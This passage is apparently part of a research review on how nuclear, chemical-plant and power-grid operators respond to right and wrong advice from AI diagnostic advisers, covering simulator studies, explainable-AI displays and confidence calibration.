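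An older Halden experiment exposed a problem with the idea of a degree of automation. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification from the simulator's records. They counted how often and for how long automatic controllers, protections and programmed sequences acted, and how much the operators did by hand. No formula based on these measures reproduced the experts' classification, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any other. They also cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that describes several airlines that gave up rigid levels of automation because pilots switch parts of an autopilot system on and off in many combinations.

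The problem is smaller for an AI adviser than for a whole plant, because the adviser's designers decide whether it names a diagnosis, selects a procedure or operates a valve, and researchers can compare those versions directly. But the total amount of automation in a control room will also depend on many other things, so a result from one plant may not apply to another with the same adviser.

Halden's researchers have also studied how well operators and automation cooperate (Skjerve and Skraaning, 2004). Transparency, or designing displays to show what the automation is doing, might improve that cooperation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports a series of experiments on transparency. It improved performance when the automation controlled individual plant components, but a third experiment did not reproduce the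 benefit when the automation took over the steps of a procedure.

An AI system that selects and carries out procedure steps is more like the automation in the third experiment than a controller for a single valve, so designers cannot assume that a window showing what the AI is doing will help. Operators may also know what the software is doing without realizing that it is doing the wrong thing. For example, a display could accurately show every step of the coolant-leak procedure when the actual problem is a broken steam generator tube.

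### A pilot study with false displays

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested what operators do when their instruments are wrong, to learn how a cyber-attack that falsified displays would affect a control room. They used Idaho National Laboratory's simulator of a pressurised water reactor, in which touch screens reproduce the full set of control panels. One licensed operator acted as supervisor and another as reactor operator. The two operators had 60 years of experience between them, according to Adams's 2019 presentation of the same title.

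The pair completed ten scenarios over three days. In one fault, two valves opened and let reactor coolant into a system that could not withstand the coolant's pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck fully open, as one did in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The operators faced each fault once with correct displays and twice with displays that falsely showed a normal state. Other malfunctions came in between so that the pair would not learn to expect these two.

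The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario. The false displays did not significantly affect the operators' ratings of their workload or performance. Eye tracking showed that the operators had looked in the area of the false displays, and they remarked that some indications did not fit the actions they had taken. In one scenario they joked that it could be a cyber-attack.

Their success is hard to interpret. The plant's automatic safety systems sometimes acted before the operators did, so the core could have stayed cooled even if the pair had not recognised the false readings. Adams and colleagues do not report how many false readings the operators recognised or how long it took them. The scenarios with correct displays came first, when the pair were still struggling to find the right panels, so comparing them with later runs is unfair. By the calculation used earlier for eight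 crews, one crew without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

The operators said that their job was to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe, and that diagnosis generally came after the plant was stable. On the first day they tried to work out what was wrong with the plant, but they then switched to simply following the procedures, which they considered more realistic. If other crews work in this way, a false diagnosis from an AI adviser may do little harm unless it changes which procedure they open. Adams proposes a future study that would mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure instead of asking them for a diagnosis.

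No AI system advised the pair, and false instrument readings differ from false advice because operators have good reason to believe their instruments and need them to check an adviser. The pilot study most closely resembles the case in which a faulty radiation monitor misleads both the AI and the crew.

### Procedures that did not fit the event

Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, show how crews can act when correct procedures are not enough. They reanalysed recordings of five licensed crews from three plants, who had completed two scenarios in 2014 on HAMMLAB's simulator of a Swedish pressurised water reactor. An expert had scored each crew's performance on the main tasks from one to five.

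One scenario was a more complicated form of the tube rupture. A blast shook the plant, and 12 minutes after the start a small leak began in steam generator 2. A tube in steam generator 3 began to leak after 20 minutes and ruptured completely by 40 minutes. The larger leak masked the smaller one. Crews could reasonably attribute the radiation reading at steam generator 2 to "shine", radiation that reaches a detector from a larger source nearby. To cool the plant without releasing radioactive steam, they had to isolate both steam generators, but the procedures did not make clear that both were damaged.

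Every crew suspected at some point that steam generator 2 might be leaking. Only crew 5 followed this up on its own initiative. Crews 1 and 2 sent a field operator for samples but never asked for the results. Crew 3 was about to make the same mistake when the field operator, played by an experimenter, called to report radiation in both steam generators. In crew 4, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor suggested several times that they test steam generator 2. The supervisor believed otherwise, and the crew dropped the idea.

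In the other scenario, coolant leaked from the reactor's cooling system into another building. The experts thought the best course was to look for the leaks, but the procedures did not require the crew to do so.

| Crew | Rupture scenario: second leak | Overall score | Coolant scenario: searched for the leaks | Score for finding them | Score for cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspected, then dropped | 3.8 | To a limited extent | 3.0 | 4 |
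| 2 | Suspected, then dropped | 3.7 | Yes | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | Found after a call from the field | 3.8 | No | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Supervisor overruled colleagues | 2.7 | No | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | Found by its own search | 4.7 | Yes | 3.3 | 1 |

Andersen and colleagues attribute much of this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Most crews formed an explanation early and kept it. Some crews first dismissed the reading at steam generator 3 as shine and later dismissed the one at steam generator 2. They had changed their minds about which steam generator was damaged but still assumed that only one was.

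The procedures may have strengthened this tendency. All five crews tried to get local samples early on, but four gave up once they had entered the emergency procedures. In the coolant scenario, several crews decided against a search because the procedures did not require one. Time pressure is not a good reason to skip the search, since the crews that searched reached the goals of the procedures about as quickly as the others.

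The analysis is exploratory, and its evidence that searching helps is mixed. In the rupture scenario, the crew that searched hardest also did best overall. In the coolant scenario, two of the three scores depended directly on finding the leaks, so a crew that did not search was bound to do badly on them. The cooldown scores show no such advantage, since crew 5 searched and scored one, while crew 3 scored four without searching. Crew 5 had also tried to repeat earlier procedures while starting the next one, which added to its workload.

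These crews had no adviser, so none of their errors was automation bias. But they show how a crew that knows the plant well can suspect the right answer and not act on it. An AI label could make this more likely by giving the crew its first explanation before anyone has looked at the instruments. AI advice could also help, because a display that listed damage to both steam generators as a possibility might have prompted crews 1 and 2 to ask for their samples. Three of the five crews went wrong without advice, so if a study gave crews wrong advice in a scenario like this one, not every error could be attributed to the advice.

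### What expertise and crew work may change

Licensed operators' knowledge should protect them from commission errors, but it is less reliable away from their own plant. Andersen and colleagues suggest that some crews decided not to search for the leaks because not searching would have been the best strategy at their own plant. An AI adviser could create a similar problem in a familiar control room, since operators may understand how a diagnostic model fails much less well than how a pump fails.

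A second person helps only if the crew acts on what that person notices, and crew 4 did not. Massaiu and Holmgren's original study of these recordings found that crews with a shift technical advisor did no better than crews without one. Five crews are too few to show that the role is useless, but they do show that it does not guarantee a benefit. This matters if a utility's safety case for an AI adviser counts the crew's cross-checks as separate lines of defence.

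An AI adviser could weaken or strengthen cross-checking within a crew. If the supervisor has accepted the AI's diagnosis, a colleague who doubts it must contradict both the supervisor and the software. If only the shift technical advisor sees the AI's diagnosis, the supervisor may have to defend a diagnosis reached without it. No study with licensed crews has compared these arrangements.

The way a crew talks may matter as much as who is in it. In the rupture scenario, crew 5 spoke of a damaged "generator or generators", while crew 1 spoke early on of "the ruptured steam generator". Crew 5 stopped often to share information and plan ahead, and its supervisor read each procedure aloud in full before anyone acted. These habits kept more than one explanation under discussion and could help protect a crew against a false label. However, the same crew handled the cooldown poorly in the other scenario,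 which is a reason not to adopt its methods wholesale.

Following procedures can both protect a crew and mislead it. In the Idaho pilot, operators relied on procedures that addressed symptoms, which, together with the plant's safety systems, kept the core cool despite false displays. In the Halden recordings, the same habit discouraged crews from looking for a second leak. Which effect dominates with an AI adviser may depend on the form of the advice. Operators can treat a diagnosis as one opinion among several, but they may be slower to question a recommended procedure because it looks more like the instructions they have learned to carry out. Requiring a check of the procedure's entry conditions before the first step could expose a wrong recommendation, since crews would be in the habit of following that instruction too.

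Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, argue that adaptive computerised procedures could significantly affect safety by influencing operators' performance. A paper procedure is the same every time, so a crew can learn its weak points in training. This is harder when the procedure changes to suit the situation.

US plants already have simulators on which crews could practise responding to an AI adviser's mistakes. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports that the NRC required these simulators for operators' examinations and requalification training after the Three Mile Island accident. Jamieson and Skraaning have asked whether training mainly in following procedures prepares crews for the problem-solving that complicated automation failures require. They claim no expertise in training, but the Halden recordings give their concern some support.

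The next evidence may come from Halden, where researchers have begun to study how operators respond when automation fails because of its connections to the rest of the plant. In a typical case, a faulty sensor leads a working system to take the wrong action. A wrong AI diagnosis caused by a falsely low reading on the condenser radiation monitor would be a failure of this kind. The researchers first want to find out whether such failures cause trouble for crews in realistic scenarios.

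## AI recommenders tested in chemical-plant and power-grid control rooms

An AI recommender, like the adviser in the tube-rupture case, works out the cause of a disturbance and chooses the response, whereas the software that licensed crews used at Halden followed written procedures. Researchers have tested one in a simulated chemical plant and another in a simulated power-grid control room. The chemical-plant adviser gave good advice and made people faster. The grid adviser often gave poor advice, and the one person who tried it often ignored it.

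### An adviser for a formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built an adviser for a simulator that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator has 80 alarms of different priorities, plus some irrelevant ones. Participants worked alone and handled three faults, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic control of nitrogen to the methanol tank fails, and pressure in the tank drops. The operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
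- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
- A temperature control in the heat-recovery section fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand does not help. The operator has to call the supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is done.

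The core of the adviser is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links the plant's readings to possible faults, actions and outcomes. It projects the plant's state ten minutes ahead and recommends the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | readings)

The sum runs over the possible faults *h*, and U(*a*, *h*) is the value of taking action *a* when the fault is *h*. Suppose, with invented figures, that when nitrogen flow is low, there is a 90 per cent chance that the controller has failed and a 10 per cent chance that the supply has. Setting the flow by hand has a utility of 0 if the controller has failed and −100 if the supply has. Switching to the backup has a utility of −20 either way. The expected utilities are −10 and −20, so the adviser recommends setting the flow by hand, which is the best choice on the evidence but will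 be wrong one time in ten.

The adviser detects faults by comparing instrument readings with the values expected in normal operation. When the controller is on automatic, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour. If the reading is far lower, the adviser infers a fault that would explain the difference. A flow meter that read falsely low would produce the same discrepancy and could mislead the adviser, much as a faulty radiation monitor could mislead one in a reactor.

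The diagram gives only a range for a control setting, for example 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, supplies an exact figure, such as 5.6. The operator sees this figure only if it falls within the range, which screens out extreme values. The check does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines both the range and which of several trained programs supplies the figure.

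### Faster responses, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three had written procedures on the screen, and 25 had the same procedures plus a box with the AI adviser's suggestions. The volunteers were part of a larger experiment, which *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes as having 92 participants in four groups with different kinds of support. Only one group had the AI.

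The table gives average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. The first action was usually to switch a control from automatic to manual, and the response was complete when the participant had made the required adjustment.

| Fault | Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | First action | 276 | 107 | <0.01 |
| Nitrogen control | Full response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
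| Nitrogen supply | First action | 267 | 63 | <0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | Full response | 361 | 155 | <0.01 |
| Temperature control | First action | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Temperature control | Full response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The adviser helped people start sooner on the two nitrogen faults, partly because the suggestion box could identify a fault before any alarm sounded. On the hardest fault, none of the differences was significant.

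*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same experiment in more detail. It gives the total number of participants as 47, although its groups add up to 48. People with the adviser had fewer alarms, and their control settings were closer to those in the operating manual. The adviser also saved time, but the consequences for the plant, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The adviser might make bad outcomes rarer in a plant where a minute's delay matters more.

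Abbas and colleagues also cite a 2012 nuclear experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to identify the right abnormal procedure. A rule-based aid cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent, which is again evidence of average benefit. This experiment is closer to the running case than the chemical-plant study is, because a false coolant-leak label would cause harm when operators choose an abnormal procedure.

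### Awareness and workload

During each run, the experimenters asked about the plant's present state and what would happen next, without stopping the simulation. People with the adviser scored significantly lower on monitoring and intervention, but not on planning. In a questionnaire after each run, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten items about awareness. The abstract of Abbas and colleagues' paper lists increased situation awareness among the benefits, which contradicts the lower scores in the paper's results.

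Over-reliance may have caused the drop in awareness, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest, but people with the adviser also had less to remember, because they had fewer alarms and opened fewer of the detailed plant displays. Lower awareness did them no visible harm while the advice was right. If the advice had been wrong, they would have remembered fewer readings that could contradict it.

The evidence that the adviser reduced workload is weaker than the abstracts of both papers suggest. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Only frustration, one of the score's six components, was lower with the adviser. If the six components were independent, at least one would look significant by chance about a quarter of the time. The group with the adviser also had a lower heart rate, but the difference was borderline, and only 31 people provided usable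 data.

### Disagreement counted as error

Eye tracking showed that people with the adviser looked mainly at the suggestion box and the control they had to adjust, while people without it looked at the procedures. This is good evidence that the suggestions held people's attention, but it does not show whether people checked them.

Abbas and colleagues measured how far each participant's control settings departed from the adviser's and counted any difference as an error. They justify this by treating the advice as optimal and noting that larger departures went with worse consequences. But participants who were already struggling would probably both depart from the advice and have worse outcomes. The measure also counts rejecting bad advice as an error.

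In the temperature-control scenario, the advice was harder to follow because the suggested setting kept changing and other alarms were sounding. People with the adviser departed further from its figures and opened more procedures than in the earlier scenarios. They may have opened more procedures because the fault took much longer to handle, which gave them more time, and because the adviser's first suggestion had not worked. The result therefore need not contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which busy people check less.

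Participants rated their trust in the adviser after all three runs. Those who had reacted faster trusted it more, but perhaps because their runs had gone well. One participant relied on the written procedures, failed to control the plant and still gave the adviser a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues think this person believed that following the advice would have worked better. Someone who saw only the trust scores would have expected this participant to be among the most likely to follow the adviser.

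Abbas and colleagues compared six selected participants. The one who relied on procedures reported the most familiarity with industry, and the one who relied only on the AI's procedure reported the least. Six people are too few to show that experience makes operators more independent, but Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024) have published the experiment's data, so other researchers could test the idea on the whole group.

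Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict when a participant was about to fail, using plant readings, alarms and the participant's use of the controls. They report 95.8 per cent accuracy in the temperature-control scenario. They propose using the model to warn operators, check their actions against expert standards, or offer to automate the recovery. They trained it on runs in which the advice was good. If the advice were wrong, the model might flag an operator who was right to ignore it.

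### When the first suggestion failed

In two of the three scenarios, the adviser's first answer did not solve the problem. When the nitrogen supply failed, the influence diagram first gave a failed control valve as the cause of the low flow. Ten seconds later, because that did not explain the readings, it changed its diagnosis and recommended the backup supply. In the temperature-control scenario, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand and, when that failed, calling the supervisor.

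These are the closest the experiment came to giving wrong advice, but they do not test for commission errors because the adviser corrected itself. A participant could do well by following each suggestion in turn without checking any. In the temperature-control scenario, participants without an adviser also started with the cooling water, so the first suggestion did not lead anyone away from what they would otherwise have done.

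The supply failure would become a real test if the panel kept wrongly showing a failed control valve for the whole run. The researchers could then count the people who go on adjusting the valve although no gas is reaching it. The flow reading would stay low after each adjustment, giving participants evidence against the advice. Ohio State University reports that the researchers behind joint activity testing don't consider good AI performance and brief training enough to make an adviser safe. The formaldehyde experiment had both, but it didn't test participants with sustained wrong advice.

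As in a reactor, several alarms may need attention at once, pressures and temperatures change over minutes, and an operator who acts late may have to shut the plant down. The participants were much less like a reactor crew, since they had no licence, little control-room experience and no colleague beside them to question a diagnosis. The adviser also faced only three faults, all of which its designers had prepared it for, whereas a reactor crew's adviser would face many more.

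### A grid operator who set the advice aside

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested ACAT, an adviser for contingency analysis. Grid operators use this analysis to find out what would go wrong if the grid lost any single line, transformer or generator, so that they can change the grid's settings in time. ACAT was an early prototype that used a neural network trained on simulated failures and worked on one model grid. The researchers tested it in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

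One grid operations expert took part over three days. After a training session, he worked through seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, always with an operations manual available, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day. The researchers recorded how long he took, how much he changed on the grid and whether any equipment was still outside its limits. They also monitored his heart and asked about his workload and trust after each trial.

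Many of ACAT's recommendations were poor. It often proposed load shedding (cutting off customers' electricity), seldom proposed raising generation, and never proposed starting an idle power plant. The participant solved every scenario without load shedding. ACAT also identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name. The participant said that interpreting a recommendation took longer than solving the problem himself, and he avoided using the tool in many scenarios.

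In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the manual on every part of the questionnaire. His average ratings in those scenarios were between 1.7 and 2.3 out of five for ACAT, and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the manual. After the first scenario he rated the two about equally for reliability and competence, but his rating of ACAT soon fell. He said he had not used ACAT enough to know how reliable it was.

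The participant relied on ACAT appropriately when he refused to shed load, because doing so would have blacked out customers unnecessarily. Wenskovitch and colleagues nevertheless call his behaviour disuse, which implies that ACAT would have helped him. That label fits better in a scenario where a transformer failed. His score for disruption to the grid, where lower is better, was 369 without ACAT and 182 with it. But he had already solved that scenario before he saw ACAT's advice, and repeating it without ACAT lowered his score to 285, so practice probably accounts for part of the improvement.

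Practice also makes it hard to tell whether ACAT slowed him down. He took longer with ACAT in four scenarios, but in three of those he used it on his first attempt, so he already knew the scenario when he worked without it. Across all the trials, ACAT had no significant effect on his time (p = 0.69).

The experiment gives some reason to hope that experts reject bad advice, but this advice was unusually easy to reject because the participant could compare it with a written rule. Under the manual, load shedding is a last resort, allowed only when voltages fall below a stated limit or certain limits on power transfer are exceeded. By contrast, if an event in a reactor were falsely labelled a coolant leak, the label would break no rule, and every later step would comply with the procedure for a coolant leak.

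He could also test a solution on a second copy of the simulator before applying it, which a reactor crew cannot do in the middle of a tube rupture. He still made a mistake in one trial with ACAT. He found a solution on the copy that removed every violation, but he was so confident fewer changes would be enough that he applied a shorter solution, which left equipment outside its limits.

The time pressure was comparable to a reactor's, since the manual required operators to correct the most serious voltage problems within 15 minutes. But the study was a pilot with one participant, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the laboratory could not bring in a whole team. His behaviour shows that an expert can dismiss a poor AI adviser, but it is not enough to estimate how many experts would.

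GridOptions, a more mature recommender, is already in use on a real grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, and they decide which to carry out, if any. Having several plans may encourage operators to compare them, and they have far longer to check them than a reactor crew has when a steam generator is filling. According to the paper, developers still need to measure how reliable such tools are and how uncertain their recommendations are. Without those measurements, operators would find it hard to judge how much to trust the tools.

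### Students, experts and what is at stake

The grid expert ignored much of the AI's advice, while the chemistry students tended to use the advice they received. This does not show that expertise protects against automation bias, because the students' AI adviser was much better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers studies outside control rooms, counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that matched their work. The studies that found bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it than studies of online workers, who are paid by the task and gain by finishing quickly.

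The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies comes from participants who have no reason to review the advice properly. If so, simulator studies that use students would overstate the risk for licensed operators, who are responsible for a real plant. The explanation is plausible, but experts also know more than students, and the survey cannot separate the effects of knowledge and motivation. It also counts nine studies but divides them into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. Parasuraman and Manzey did find automation bias in experts, so a utility would be unwise to assume that its operators are immune.

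### A model of trusting an adviser's silence

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Venger and Dozortsev (2023) gave deliberately faulty AI advice about an industrial process to a computer model rather than a human operator. The process drifts at random, and an accident happens if its hazard level passes a limit. The AI looks two steps ahead and raises an alarm if it forecasts an accident. In one setting, regardless of the forecast, it also raises an alarm at 15 per cent of steps and stays silent at 10 per cent.

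The simulated operator can estimate the hazard level only roughly. Suppose that the accident limit is 100. After an alarm, the operator lets the process run if the estimate is 60 or less, stops it if the estimate is above 80, and gathers more information if it is in between. When there is no alarm, both thresholds rise with the operator's trust in the AI, *h*, which runs from 0 to 1:

new threshold = old threshold + *h* × (100 − old threshold)

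With *h* at 0.5, the thresholds become 80 and 90. An operator whose estimate is 85 would stop the process after an alarm, but without one would only check it. With *h* at 1, both thresholds reach 100, and the operator neither checks nor stops until the AI raises an alarm. The model thus quantifies omission errors. A crew with *h* at 1 would trust the AI enough to leave a slowly leaking steam generator tube alone for as long as the AI's display showed no alarm.

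Venger and Dozortsev found that the best balance between taking risks, checking and stopping depended on how fast the hazard grew and how often the AI raised false alarms or missed real danger. In their model too, checking is worthwhile only if operators have an independent source of information and enough time to use it. A crew would usually have both during a slow tube leak, but might have neither in the first minutes after a rupture.

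## Explanations, confidence displays and answers from language models

An AI adviser can show its reasons, a confidence figure or the relevant plant readings along with its diagnosis. It can also withhold the diagnosis until the supervisor has made his own. In the running example, any of these might lead the crew to notice that containment pressure is flat, but some could also make the false diagnosis of a coolant leak more convincing.

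### Better judgement or just more suspicion

A display can change how readily crews accept advice without making them any better at telling right advice from wrong. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes a way to study trust in language models at nuclear plants that would separate the two effects. In signal detection theory, a person's ability to discriminate is

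*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

where *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.64.

Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that crews accept 95 per cent of right advice and 45 per cent of wrong advice. Their *d*′ is 1.64 + 0.13, or 1.77. A caution on the screen then makes them more suspicious, and they accept 80 per cent of right advice and 18 per cent of wrong advice. Their *d*′ is still about 1.76, so they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the adviser is 94 per cent accurate, the caution prevents between one and two acceptances of wrong advice in every 100 disturbances and causes 14 more rejections of right advice. That could be worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis is far more dangerous than a delay.

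### Explainable diagnosis for reactors

Researchers at the Ulsan institute in South Korea have designed several aids that show operators more than a label. Cho and Lee's display also lets the crew call up the plant systems involved in a diagnosis and the readings that contributed most to it, and compare each of the procedure's entry conditions with the current value. They have not tested the display with operators, and they expect trust in such tools to grow only gradually at plants.

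The entry conditions are written rules that do not depend on the AI, but they will reveal that the tube rupture has been mislabelled as a coolant leak only if they include a sign that a tube rupture does not produce, such as rising containment pressure. Pressure and level in the reactor's cooling system fall in both events, so if the coolant-leak procedure requires only those signs, its entry conditions will be met despite the wrong label.

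Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, concentrate on the reasons. Their neural network uses 391 readings from 30 systems and components of a simulated pressurised water reactor. To explain a diagnosis, a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network and shares out the credit among the readings. At each layer, node *j* receives

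*R*ⱼ = Σᵢ (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵢ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖᵢ) × *R*ᵢ

Here *R*ᵢ is the credit already assigned to node *i* in the next layer, *a*ⱼ is the output of node *j*, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection between them. A small constant, left out here, prevents division by zero. The components with the most credit appear on a map of the plant.

The researchers then simplify the result by keeping only the readings that support the diagnosis, so that conflicting information does not confuse the operator. They also remove causes that make no physical sense, using a model of how mass and energy flow through the plant.

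The map is easier to read when it shows only the readings that support the network's label and when a filter removes physically absurd parts of the explanation, but both steps could hide an error. Suppose the network mislabels a tube rupture as a coolant leak because pressure and level are falling, although the flat containment pressure counted against that label. The map would highlight the falling readings and leave out the flat one, which the crew most needs. The filter would remove absurd parts of the explanation that are a sign the network may be wrong.

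Shin and colleagues claim that their concept fosters trust, but their summary does not mention testing it with operators. A clear visualisation can also foster trust in a wrong answer. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts could over-trust a language model's wrong output when it came with a helpful-looking visualisation.

In *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI*, Shin, Bae and Lee (2025), from the same group, make better use of odd explanations. They trained a second model on the explanation patterns that normally accompany each event, and it marks a diagnosis as untrustworthy if its explanation does not fit the pattern. On simulator data, it caught about 80 per cent of misdiagnoses. They say this improves operators' trust, but they tested the models, not operators. *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an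 Explainable Diagnostic Model* describes the same two-step method and also presents greater trust as an aim.

The value of such a check depends on how often it flags right diagnoses, which the summary does not report. If the adviser is 94 per cent accurate, six diagnoses in every 100 are wrong, and the second model flags about five of them. If it also flags 5 per cent of the right ones, it adds nearly five false warnings, so about half of all warnings are false. A diagnosis without a warning is then right almost 99 per cent of the time. Crews would have good reason to accept such diagnoses, but would be less prepared for the one disturbance in 100 where the diagnosis is wrong and no warning appears.

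The check that Shin, Bae and Lee call independent uses the first model's explanations, so a condenser radiation monitor that reads falsely low could cause errors in both models.

*Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports an experiment at Halden in the spring of 1991 in which operators used DISKET, a Japanese expert system that reasoned from written rules, on a full-scope simulator. DISKET improved the quality of their diagnoses, which is evidence that operators can benefit from diagnostic advice. However, the overall improvement does not show how they responded when the advice was wrong.

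In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) showed people at a nuclear conference a program for maintenance staff that diagnoses faults in cooling-water pumps and explains its results. When asked about it, the attendees gave answers suggesting that they would be comfortable acting on a recommendation that came with enough information, even if they did not understand the algorithm. Such comfort is an attitude that could lead to good or bad decisions. Walker and colleagues planned a further study to compare decisions made with and without the program's recommendation.

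### When an explanation exposes an error

Explanations seem to work best when people can check them at a glance. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the image led to it. The heatmap improved their performance. A worker can quickly check the marked spot for a scratch without having to trust the AI.

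*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) finds a similar pattern when people see an AI's two leading answers. The suggestions helped when they made the right answer easy to verify, for example by narrowing a long text down to one hypothesis. They failed when checking them took more effort than giving one's own first answer, or when a wrong suggestion distracted from careful reasoning. On tedious questions that a careful person could have answered alone, people seemed to use even a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

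This gives some support to Cho and Lee's ranked list, provided that the crew can see the second candidate. A crew that sees both "coolant leak" and "tube rupture" can use the containment readings to distinguish them quickly, but if it sees only the first, it has to think of the other itself.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared explanations with plain evidence, which is closer to the choice a control-room designer faces. They had people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made the wrong ones plausible and similar in style to the right ones. One group checked each answer against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

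Both the three paragraphs and the explanation saved time. People with the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the whole article, whereas people with the explanation trusted the answers more and missed more of the errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that this problem was worse for complex answers. The model was instructed to justify the answers, although some of its explanations gave reasons why a wrong answer was wrong instead. Some commercial tools may be more balanced, but an aid that shows only the readings that support a diagnosis is similarly one-sided.

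Irons and colleagues' software chose the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and these could still contain the fact that contradicted it. The equivalent in a control room would be a small set of live readings. If a display chose these by their relevance to a coolant leak, it would include containment pressure but might leave out condenser radiation.

Explanations can also help in diagnosis tasks. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people used an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft, once with explanations and once without. They performed better with explanations and had more trust, situation awareness and confidence. The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust. The study had only about ten people at each level of accuracy, so it could easily have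 missed a real difference, but it offers no evidence that the extra trust went to the more accurate agents.

In Zhang's experiments, members of the public doing simple tasks relied too much on AI recommendations, especially when the decision was hard and after repeated use. Plant managers would most want crews to check the AI's advice under those conditions.

### Confidence that can be wrong

A confidence figure is well calibrated if, among all the diagnoses that carry 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are right. A diagnostic network's percentages need not have this property. Such networks commonly turn a score for each known event into a percentage with the softmax formula:

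*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose a network can identify only three events, and it scores a coolant leak at 4, a tube rupture at 1 and a pump fault at 0. The coolant leak gets a confidence of 94 per cent. Now suppose the plant's condition is unlike anything in the training data and every score is three points lower. The coolant leak still gets 94 per cent, because the formula that converts scores to percentages depends only on the differences between them. The percentage therefore measures only how far one event's score is above the others, and it can be high even when none of the events fits the plant's condition.

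People are poor at noticing when an AI's stated confidence is miscalibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared users of a well-calibrated AI with users of overconfident and underconfident ones. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI recognised this. They adopted 70 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 57 per cent in the well-calibrated group, and their rate of misuse was 41 per cent, compared with 28 per cent. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other groups', so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

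An accurate confidence figure does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who saw the AI's confidence relied on it less when it was wrong, but they also rejected more of its right answers, and their overall performance did not improve. This looks like the effect of the caution in the invented example, which made crews more suspicious of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. People whose confidence in their own answers was misplaced also relied on the AI inappropriately more often, whether or not the AI's confidence was accurate. A supervisor who is wrongly sure of his own diagnosis may therefore not benefit from seeing an accurate percentage beside the AI's diagnosis.

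A confidence figure for the whole diagnosis also doesn't show the source of the doubt. A crew that sees "Coolant leak, 60 per cent" has a reason to hesitate but doesn't know what to check. A message that the diagnosis depends on a doubtful condenser radiation monitor would direct them to the steam generator levels.

### Committing to a diagnosis first

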